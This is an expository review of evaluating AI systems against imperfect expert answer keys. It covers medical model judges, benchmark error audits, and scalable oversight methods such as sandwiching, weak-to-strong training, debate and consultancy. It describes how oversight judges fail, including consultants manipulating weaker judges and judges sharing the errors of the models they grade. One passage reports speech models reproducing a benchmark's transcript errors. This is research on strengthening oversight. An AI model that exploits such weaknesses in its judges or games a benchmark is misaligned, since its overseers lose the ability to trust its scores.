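### Judges that agree with clinicians and pass unsafe answers

A model judge can also agree with clinicians about answers most of the time and still miss the unsafe ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a 2026 evaluation of a decision-support system for children's medicine. The model judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when asked to pass or fail each answer, the same judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians rated unsafe. Panels of several models matched the physicians' ratings no better than the best single judge, and the judges agreed more with one another than with the physicians.

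The review uses invented examples to show how this can happen. In each, clinicians and a judge decide whether 100 notes are safe. The last column adds Cohen's kappa.

| Unsafe notes | Unsafe notes missed | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 95% | 0.64 |

The judge in the third row never calls a note unsafe, yet its agreement is as high as that of the judge in the fourth row, which catches every unsafe note. The two judges have different kappas, but a judge would still score lower on both measures for correctly flagging a danger the clinicians had overlooked.

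Model judges have particular trouble noticing missing information. Researchers removed one fact from each of a set of medical visit notes. Eight judge designs could tell the intact note from the shortened one little better than chance, though they were good at spotting added or altered facts. Telling the judge to check for completeness didn't help. Detection partly recovered when the judge had to check the note for each fact from the conversation, one at a time.

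The judge's instructions can affect the results more than the system being judged does. In an audit of three commercial programs that write notes, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Either figure means little if a developer reports it without the instructions. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used model judges, 13 hadn't checked them against any human expert.

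### When physicians disagree with one another

Low agreement among physicians can mean that some of them are wrong, or that the question has more than one acceptable answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues want evaluators to decide in advance which applies to each criterion. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to seek emergency care if the chest pain returns, and a program writes up the visit. If two physicians disagree about whether the note contains that instruction, one of them has misread it, and they can settle the question by rereading the note. But they could disagree about whether the note is complete enough without either being wrong, because one good physician may want more detail than another.

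Abou Mrad and colleagues would score a judge against the settled answer for the first kind of criterion. For the second, they would keep all the physicians' ratings and report where the judge's rating falls among them. The judge's rating can then fall inside or outside the range of reasonable opinion, but it can't be right where all the physicians are wrong, so there are no justified disagreements to credit.

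Confusing factual criteria with matters of opinion can make scores too high or too low. If an evaluator treats a factual criterion as a matter of opinion, one careless physician's mistake widens the range of accepted answers, and a system that makes the same mistake passes. If the evaluator settles a matter of opinion by vote, systems lose points for answers that many good physicians would have given. HealthBench, where physicians agreed 55–75% of the time, could contain many criteria of both kinds. If every judgment had a right answer and physicians agreed on 65% of them, the bound in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* would limit the average physician's accuracy to √0.65, or about 81%. That figure is meaningless if many of the criteria are matters of opinion.

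It isn't always clear which kind a criterion is. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but agreed only slightly to fairly on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Some of those warnings may have pointed to real dangers that two of the three missed. Calling the disagreement defensible would hide that possibility, and only further evidence about the patients could show whether the dangers were real.

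Rubric authors are also tempted to keep only the criteria that physicians label consistently. This makes the benchmark more reliable, but some of the dropped criteria may concern points that a minority of physicians understand better than the rest. Abou Mrad and colleagues ask that every report on a judge list the dropped criteria. They also ask for a random check of cases where the judge and clinicians agree, since both can make the same mistake.

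### Studies in clinics

Researchers have begun to test language models on patients whose diagnosis nobody knows yet. Microsoft plans a study of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That comparison alone would only measure agreement with physicians, so the researchers will also have to follow the patients to learn which assessments were correct.

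A study of Google's AMIE at the same hospital did this on a small scale. 凤凰网 reports that 98 patients chatted with AMIE by text at home before seeing a doctor, while a physician supervised every conversation. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's record. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it in 90% of cases, and its top three had included it in 75%. Blinded reviewers rated AMIE's lists about as highly as the doctors' but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective.

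The doctors could read the conversation or a summary before the visit, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnosis it was later scored against. Many complaints also clear up without a test to confirm their cause, and in those cases the final diagnosis in the record is the doctor's opinion. The study had no group of patients without AMIE, so it can't show whether patients were better off with it.

The largest test so far took place in Nairobi, where OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health studied a tool called AI Consult. It runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record and interrupts only if it detects a likely mistake. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

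This is better evidence than a benchmark, because the patients were real and unselected and the clinicians were free to ignore the advice. But physicians decided what counted as an error, and they judged from the written record. If AI Consult prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care. If a clinician followed correct advice that contradicted the reviewers' beliefs, the reviewers would have counted it as an error.

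Penda also asked patients afterwards how they were. Among those who saw a clinician with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need answers from about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, even if they randomized every patient separately. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a tool could prevent many errors there and barely change how patients feel a week later.

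## Science exams, proofs and experiments: when the system corrects the answer key

Experts can sometimes settle a dispute over a calculation by checking the working until they find the mistake. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems based on current research in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own code, got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3.

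The physicists who contributed the problems also supplied the answers. Because a formula can take many equivalent forms, the team asked for numbers instead. In one problem, the agents had to calculate, for two specific masses, how quickly hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a material.

At first, Astra appeared to have failed several more problems. When the team reviewed these with the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected them, Astra's answer turned out to be right every time. The experts probably knew Astra's answers when they rechecked their work, which could have swayed them. But anyone can confirm a wrong step in a derivation once it is pointed out, so a corrected error is better evidence than a change of opinion.

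Two problems left a convention open, and the team accepted the versions that appeared in the agents' answers. Astra still failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either, and the intended solution depends on a loose reading of the question.

The score of 49 could still be slightly too high. Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking only the answers that didn't match the experts'. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, Astra would have got the point and nobody would have had a reason to recheck the answer. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

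### Wrong answers in the key

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who answered questions written by others in their field chose the answer in the key 65% of the time. In a quarter of the other cases, they said afterwards that they had made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the share of questions with expert support to 74% (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25), so up to 26% could be flawed.

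One argument is that evaluators should treat the 74% agreement rate as the benchmark's ceiling. Up to that point, a model that scores higher probably knows more science, but beyond it the model may just be getting better at predicting the question writers' mistakes. The benchmark remains useful for weaker models.

The argument works as a warning, but 74% is a rough estimate of the ceiling. Some experts will have been wrong without realizing it, so more than 74% of the questions could be sound, and a model that scores 85% may be answering more of them correctly than the people who checked them. Experts can also agree with a wrong key, so the share of sound questions could be lower too.

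Most evaluators use a smaller version, GPQA Diamond. It includes a question only if both experts chose the answer in the key, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. This removes many bad questions, but it also removes sound ones that only their author could answer, which are where a system better than most experts would stand out.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research, found that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, put the error rate at 18% in its own check. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a wrong or physically impossible reference answer in 16 of 99 physics questions. Others had more than one defensible answer, such as a question about metal fatigue that assumed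 a limit of 10 million load cycles, although 1 million is an equally standard choice.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found a flawed question or answer in at least 86 of 202 physics questions from the exam. Their figure is higher partly because they also counted missing assumptions. Some errors were simple. One question asked for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. The key gave −√2, but neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The correct answer is 2 − √2.

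The exam's design probably made such errors more common, because Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, rejected questions that language models answered correctly. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong key. If the models solve 80% of the other 950 and never match a wrong key, the filter leaves 190 questions with correct keys and all 50 with wrong ones, raising the error rate from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers were supposed to catch bad questions, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to check it fully.

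In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam, confirming 668 questions as released, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't count toward the score. On questions where they changed the wording or the final answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 20.0% to 50.2%. If the revisions are right, the errors had put the two models in the wrong order on those questions. Across the whole exam, most models gained 8 to 10 points and Opus 4.6 stayed ahead of GPT-5.2. Zhai and colleagues used language models to help find errors and suggest repairs, so some of the new answers may be biased toward those that models tend to give.

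### Checking only the disputed answers

Rechecking a hard exam takes experts a lot of time, so evaluators often recheck only the questions where a system's answer differs from the key. This is enough to compare the system's accuracy with the key's, because the questions where they agree cancel out, as in the formula d(2w − 1).

Checking only the answers on which the system and the key disagree isn't enough to establish how accurate the system is, because nobody looks at the mistakes they share. Medical statisticians call this problem *discrepant-analysis bias*. It arises when researchers compare a new test with an imperfect older one and give a third, better test only to patients on whom the first two disagree.

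Suppose an exam has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on 8. One system answers every question correctly. Another has memorized the key. A third correctly answers 88 of the 92 questions where the key is right and 3 of the 8 where it is wrong, and repeats the key's mistake on the other 5.

| System | First score | Answers reviewed | Score after review | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
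| Always right | 92 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Memorized the key | 100 | 0 | 100 | 92 |
| Shares 5 of the key's mistakes | 93 | 7 | 96 | 91 |

Before the review, the system that is always right has the lowest score. Afterwards it ties with the one that memorized the key. In each case,

score after review = accuracy + share of questions on which system and key make the same mistake

so the review can overstate a system's accuracy but never understate it, provided that the reviewers settle each dispute correctly.

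Evaluators can fix the comparison between systems by applying every correction to all of them. The first system's disputes expose all eight wrong keys, and the second system's score then falls to 92. Experts should review every question on which any system departed from the key. The systems all gave the same answer to each remaining question, so the gaps between their scores will be correct. The scores themselves may still be too high. Experts can estimate by how much by reviewing a random sample of the undisputed answers. If they check 60 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the undisputed answers are wrong.

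Some speech recognition systems behave much like the system that memorized the answer key. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark of European Parliament recordings in which about 3% of the words in the reference transcripts appear to be wrong. For example, where a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", the transcript may have only "Mr President". The highest-scoring open models tended to reproduce the transcript's mistakes instead of what the speaker said.

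A review of disputed answers would miss this, because the models' answers match the key. Lebryk and colleagues also silenced numbers in the recordings, and some models transcribed the exact number that had been removed. This test needs no expert, since a system using only the audio should rarely get the number right. The behavior often weakened with recordings of new speakers, so these models can transcribe more faithfully than they do on the benchmark.

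### A physics audit that reviewed the disputes

On four of their six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only the answers marked wrong. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions, and physics PhD students examined the 250 answers marked wrong but not the 252 marked correct. The students attributed 143 of the failures to a flawed question or key, 95 to the automatic grader and only 12 to the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is equal.

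The students could also see an AI-generated review of each case, which may have influenced them. When two students judged the same case, they disagreed 29% of the time, and a third review settled the disagreement.

On the physics part of HLE, this procedure favored GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers determined which questions were reviewed. The model had up to five attempts at each of the 202 questions, and the grader accepted an answer on 104. Reviewers excluded 86 of the other 98 as flawed, leaving 116 questions, of which GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed 104 (90%). The selection therefore largely guaranteed it a high score on the new set. It averaged 78.7% over four new attempts, up from 47.3% on the original questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had scored almost the same on the original questions (47.0%), rose to 75.7%. Fable 5's answers did not affect which questions were dropped, so the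 selection may explain the new three-point gap.

On the other two benchmarks, experts reviewed questions regardless of how the model had answered them. They found flaws in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and other condensed matter, and in 21 of the 56 in CritPt, which covers many areas of physics. They repaired all but three of the flawed questions. One CritPt question asked for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give results that differ by a factor of four.

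After the repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87% on both benchmarks. It had scored 61% on CMT-Benchmark before, and its published score on the full CritPt was 32%. Even with CritPt's original wording, it scored 83% against answers the reviewers derived themselves. So the main conclusion, that the original scores were far too low, doesn't depend on reviewing only disputes. But the reviewers were allowed to use AI tools, so here too an expert and a model could have made the same mistake.

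Evaluators can also find suspicious questions by comparing several systems' results, rather than relying on one system's disagreements with the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked statistics exam questions on which at most one model agreed with the key, and found two wrong keys. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for questions whose results don't fit the rest of the exam, such as those that strong models fail and weak ones pass. Up to 84% of the questions it flagged had real flaws. This method can expose a wrong key that some models match, but not one that every model matches.

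### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can check proofs. People or AI systems write out definitions, a theorem and its proof in a language called Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on whether mathematicians believe a step or would have thought of it themselves.

AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, and Chandra and colleagues give the "dying percolation conjecture" as an example. The conjecture concerns an infinite grid in two or more dimensions, where each link between neighboring points is open with the same probability, independently of the others. Below a critical probability, the open links form only finite clusters, and above it, an infinite cluster appears. The proof, which has a Lean version, establishes that exactly at the critical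 probability, a given point has zero chance of belonging to an infinite cluster.

People don't have to judge the argument, but they do have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture mathematicians have in mind. If someone accidentally defined the grid as finite, it couldn't contain an infinite cluster, so the chance of one would trivially be zero. Lean would accept the proof, but the real conjecture would still be unproven.

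Someone therefore has to read the definitions of the grid, a cluster and the critical value, and make sure that the proof doesn't assume any extra axioms. This usually takes far less work than checking a long proof. If two teams separately wrote formal statements of the same theorem, mathematicians could also use Lean to prove the two equivalent. That would catch a slip in one statement, but not a misunderstanding both teams shared.

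### Research choices and their results

Most research doesn't end in a proof, but sometimes an evaluator can measure what an experiment achieved. Suppose a model and several human experts each choose experiments to find a longer-lasting battery. The same laboratory runs all the experiments, so differences in lab skill can't explain a better result. The evaluator then counts how many experiments each needed to reach a given battery life.

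If the best expert needed 100 experiments to reach a result and the model needed 50, the model was twice as efficient, even if the experts thought its choices odd. An odd experiment would earn credit if it led to a better battery. Otherwise it would only add to the model's count. A single success could be luck, so the comparison should cover several tasks.

The best human attempt is harder to beat than the average expert. But scoring against it requires a result that someone can measure within the test, so an experiment whose value becomes clear years later gets no credit. People have also already decided which problem is worth working on.

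Experts who read a system's work can also find weaknesses that a score doesn't show. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol got right at most once in four attempts, even after the corrections. In all four attempts at one question, the model found the three numbers it was asked to add (48, 16 and 128) but then added their reciprocals. In all four attempts at another, about a projectile that explodes in flight, it used a correct rule about the center of mass that doesn't apply when the fragments can land at different times. The score records both as wrong answers, without distinguishing losing track of the question from misapplying a rule.

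An exam with one final answer per question also can't show whether a system would ask good questions, because someone else has already chosen them. A researcher can be good at choosing the next experiment when the goal is clear but poor at deciding which problems matter.

Physicists report a similar gap in current AI agents. Chandra and colleagues say, from experience rather than measurements, that agents have poor taste in new problems and rarely switch to a more tractable one when stuck. Ansari and colleagues had agents try several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none.

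Grading research by hand brings back expert judgment, but the risk of misgrading depends on the kind of fault being judged. A grader who couldn't do a better analysis can still see that a report buries its main finding. However, if graders wrongly considered a model's sound method unsound, the model would lose marks for it.

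## Scalable oversight: testing weaker judges on questions with known answers

People can sometimes judge work they couldn't have done themselves, but this gets harder as the work moves further beyond their abilities. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks they can't fully judge unaided, for example by having one system criticize another's answers. These methods are hard to test because nobody can tell whether a method judged an answer correctly without knowing whether the answer is right.

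Researchers can put a judge in roughly the position that experts would be in with a system that surpasses them. They choose a judge weaker than the best available, such as a person without the relevant training or a small model, and hide better answers until scoring so that they can count the judge's mistakes. A system gets credit in these tests for being right where the weak judge was wrong, but not for being right where the hidden answers are wrong.

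### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021) observed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that GPT-3, an early language model, had learned a great deal about medicine and could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. In Go, wins and losses are enough to bring out everything a program can do, but no program can score health advice that way.

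Cotra's proposal, now called *sandwiching*, is to pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the result only at the end.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first test, with two simplifications. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Both tasks used multiple-choice questions with four options. One used exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

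| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than the model alone, so they weren't simply accepting its answers. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic. Some asked about each option in a new conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. But people still accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions.

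The test was small, with five people per task and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues left out two people, one from each group, who had scored 84% and 89% without help, above the model's best result. Leaving them out kept the model ahead of the unaided participants, as the sandwiching design requires, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. A bigger departure from the real problem is that participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. People overseeing a system that surpasses every expert would have no such feedback.

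### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the person with a small model. The experiment, carried out at OpenAI, has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task. This is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor answer new questions, and train a much stronger model, the student, on those answers, mistakes included.
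3. Train another copy of the strong model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

In an image-recognition test, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student that learned from it was right 64.2% of the time, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The PGR was therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%, meaning the student covered about two-fifths of the distance from the supervisor's accuracy to the ceiling.

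The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three groups of tasks.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | PGR with the best added techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the largest student with the weakest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Higher when training went through models of intermediate size |
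| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 30–40%, but only by using correct answers to decide when to stop training |

The last row has the weakest results, and its task is the closest to real oversight, since developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

PGR also doesn't show whether training improved the student, because it compares the student with its supervisor rather than with its own earlier performance. Suppose a strong model solves 50% of a set of puzzles before training, its supervisor solves 20%, and the ceiling is 70%. If training on the supervisor's answers leaves the student at 40%, the PGR is 20/50 = 40%, even though training lowered its score by ten percentage points. On the chess puzzles, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without any of this training.

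### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

The student's training rewards it for matching the supervisor. If it matched perfectly, the PGR would be zero.

Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is the level a perfect student would reach. On yes-or-no questions,

agreement − supervisor's accuracy = share where both are wrong − share where only the supervisor is right

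A positive result means the student repeated more of the supervisor's mistakes than it added of its own.

When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it picked up the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. Stopping when agreement with the supervisor was highest doesn't require them, but it gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at the best moment. Deep Thought's programmers had the same problem in chess, where agreement with grandmasters kept rising after the program's play had peaked.

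Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. One explanation is that a small model's errors act like random noise when a large model trains on them. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with random ones, the student copied few of them and was much more accurate than its labels. In another test, the supervisor was built from a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. That student was only slightly more accurate than its supervisor.

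*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) formalized this by showing that the student's gain over the supervisor roughly equals its disagreement with the supervisor, so lower agreement means a larger gain. This makes sense if the student can represent the truth but not the supervisor's mistakes, because whatever it fails to copy is then the supervisor's error. The result doesn't hold for arbitrary disagreement, such as flipping the supervisor's answers at random.

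### A loss that lets the student keep its own answer

Ordinary training penalizes the student for every departure from the supervisor's label, including the justified ones. Burns and colleagues therefore mixed the student's own answer into the target:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's answer + α × student's answer

The supervisor's answer is a probability of "yes", and the student's is rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

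Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 10% and the student assigns it 80%, which counts as 1. Ordinary training would pull the student's estimate toward 10%. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 1 = 77.5%, so the student's estimate hardly changes.

This gives credit for justified disagreement during training, because a student that is confidently right is no longer penalized for contradicting a wrong label. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings, the student gave the correct answer more often than it agreed with its supervisor.

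But the formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true, so it protects the student's confident mistakes as much as its correct answers. On yes-or-no questions, the student's disagreements with the supervisor help only if the student is right in more than half of them. That is likely when the student is far stronger, but unlikely when the two are close. The new loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It would also do harm if the student had picked up a popular misconception from its training text and the supervisor's label was correct.

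The rounding adds another risk because it counts exactly half of each batch of questions as "yes". This suited these tasks because the researchers had balanced them, but if only 10% of the right answers were "yes", it would push the student toward a false "yes" on at least 40% of the questions. Burns and colleagues note that the cutoff would have to change for unbalanced tasks, and they saw poor results from related losses on heavily unbalanced data.

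### What the supervisor contributes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with openly available models, using 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 of the language tasks. The students averaged 75.1% before training and the supervisors 79.2%. The students reached 82.5% after training on the supervisors' answers, compared with 86.3% after training on correct answers. The PGR calculated from these averages is 3.3/7.1, or 46%, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

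The rerun challenges Burns and colleagues' view that the supervisor draws out what the strong model already knows. Goel and colleagues found that the supervisor also passes on knowledge of its own. The students correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor had got right and the ceiling model had got wrong. Some of those correct answers may be luck, since a yes-or-no answer can easily flip from one training run to another. But students also gained more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's, even after adjusting for the difference in accuracy.

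A student could therefore exceed the supposed ceiling. One that combined everything it and its supervisor knew would score 89.2%, and measured against that score, the same students recovered 33% of the gap instead of 46%. These supervisors had knowledge to add because they had trained on correct answers to the task they were supervising. A person supervising a system that surpasses all experts may have much less to add.

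### Debate and critique

Judges who can't find the flaw in an answer can often confirm it once someone points it out. *Critique* uses this by having one model look for problems in another model's work. Critics can also invent problems, so it helps to have someone answer the critic. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. Supporters of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth against an opponent who knows the subject.

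In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions about science-fiction stories. Debaters who had read the story could quote from it to a judge who had not, and a tool marked whether each quotation was genuine. For comparison, they used *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the model. Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

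| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap. Human judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. They gave about two-thirds of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right.

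The most encouraging result is that judges reached the right answer more often when debaters were more persuasive. More persuasive consultants had the opposite effect. Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the ones a judge was likely to find convincing. Any training that rewards a judge's approval partly trains models to persuade, so a method that works better as models become more persuasive has an advantage.

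The setup favored debate, though. The judges lacked only information, not ability, and the genuine quotations supplied part of what was missing. Khan and colleagues point out that without the quotations, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story. The test also used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the answer in the key, so it included no case in which a debater could have been right and all those readers wrong.

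Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, got weaker results using models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge but the weakest, although giving the judge the text worked better. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all. It slightly improved GPT-3.5's performance as a judge and produced no reliable gain for Gemini Pro 1.0. The weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters both did better answering alone than after reading a debate.

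Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges did poorly because developers train models to answer questions, not to judge arguments. The team didn't train judges for the task, so this remains a guess.

They also had the stronger model defend the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how people would use such a system. On the text questions where nobody had extra information, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. A lone consultant was about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the model, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, but they also rejected more of the right ones. On those questions, the strongest judge was about as accurate with or without an opponent, while weaker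 judges were less accurate with one.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) later tested debate on questions designed to invite common misconceptions. Judges did better as their general ability increased, but more capable debaters were no more successful than less capable ones. This suggests that a good judge can resist persuasive debaters, provided the debaters actually oppose each other, which two copies of the same system might not do.

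### Agent score difference

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) objects to scoring these methods by the judge's accuracy at all. If a system is right 90% of the time, a judge that believes whatever it says will be too. That score would beat most of the results above, even though the judge provides no oversight.

They propose measuring how much more a method rewards true arguments than false ones. The *agent score difference* is

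ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after a system has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after a system has argued for that instead. The two come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29, and honesty pays slightly. For the judge who believes everything, it is log 1 − log 1 = 0.

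Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this measure on 100 grade-school math problems, with a small model as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as the debaters and consultants. They replaced the logarithms with squared errors because the logarithm of a zero probability is infinite. Debate had the highest score. Consultancy scored lower than letting the judge answer alone, apparently because talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The dishonest arguments came from models told to argue for a false answer, and a system with its own reasons to deceive might argue more persuasively.

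An average ASD can also hide failures on the questions that matter most. Suppose the score is +1 on the 85% of questions where the judge leans toward the truth and −1 on the other 15%. The average looks good at +0.70, but a system that chooses the highest-scoring answer to each question will repeat the judge's mistake on all of the 15% and be 85% accurate. Evaluators should therefore report the ASD separately for questions that the judge gets wrong without help, where a positive score means that the method rewards a system for correcting its judge.

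### Judges that make the same mistakes

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use models to grade answers. A model that grades answers from its own knowledge measures whether they agree with its own, and it will catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one.

Goel and colleagues measure how similar two models' mistakes are by building on error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each model is right or wrong. If each model is right 90% of the time and they err independently, they are both right or both wrong on 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82% of questions. If the actual share is 91%, error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5 questions in every 100, instead of the 1 expected by chance. On yes-or-no questions, a model judging the other from its own knowledge would therefore miss more than half of the other's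 10 mistakes per 100 questions. Goel and colleagues' version also checks whether two wrong answers are the same and accounts for the probability each model assigned to each option.

Nine models, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model. It ranked the two in the wrong order and was far too generous to both, since the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

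A judge from another developer may still share a system's mistakes. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. This is a correlation, and they could not test whether making a judge less similar to a system would make the judge's marks fairer. If the trend holds for newer models, model judges will become less useful as checks on one another just as people come to depend on them more. It would also reduce what a student model can gain from its supervisor.

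### From expert level to beyond it

The hidden answers in all these experiments come from human experts or established facts. When a method works, it shows that a weaker judge can get closer to expert level. The experiments don't directly test whether the method could help experts reach answers that no expert has, so that remains an inference.

The case for extending these results to questions beyond human expertise is that the methods depend on the gap between judge and system, not on how the judge compares with humans in general. In a proper sandwiching test, the judge never sees the experts' answers, so its task is much the same whether or not those answers exist. If a method works across many gaps and improves as the systems do, it would be odd for it to fail exactly where human expertise ends.

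Some trends fit this. On the language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap, and in debates over hidden texts, better debaters produced better verdicts. People could also keep the jumps small by checking a slightly superhuman system and then using it to help supervise the next one. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this in chess, using two intermediate-sized models, and recovered more of the gap than with a single large jump. But this approach helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in predicting which replies people prefer.

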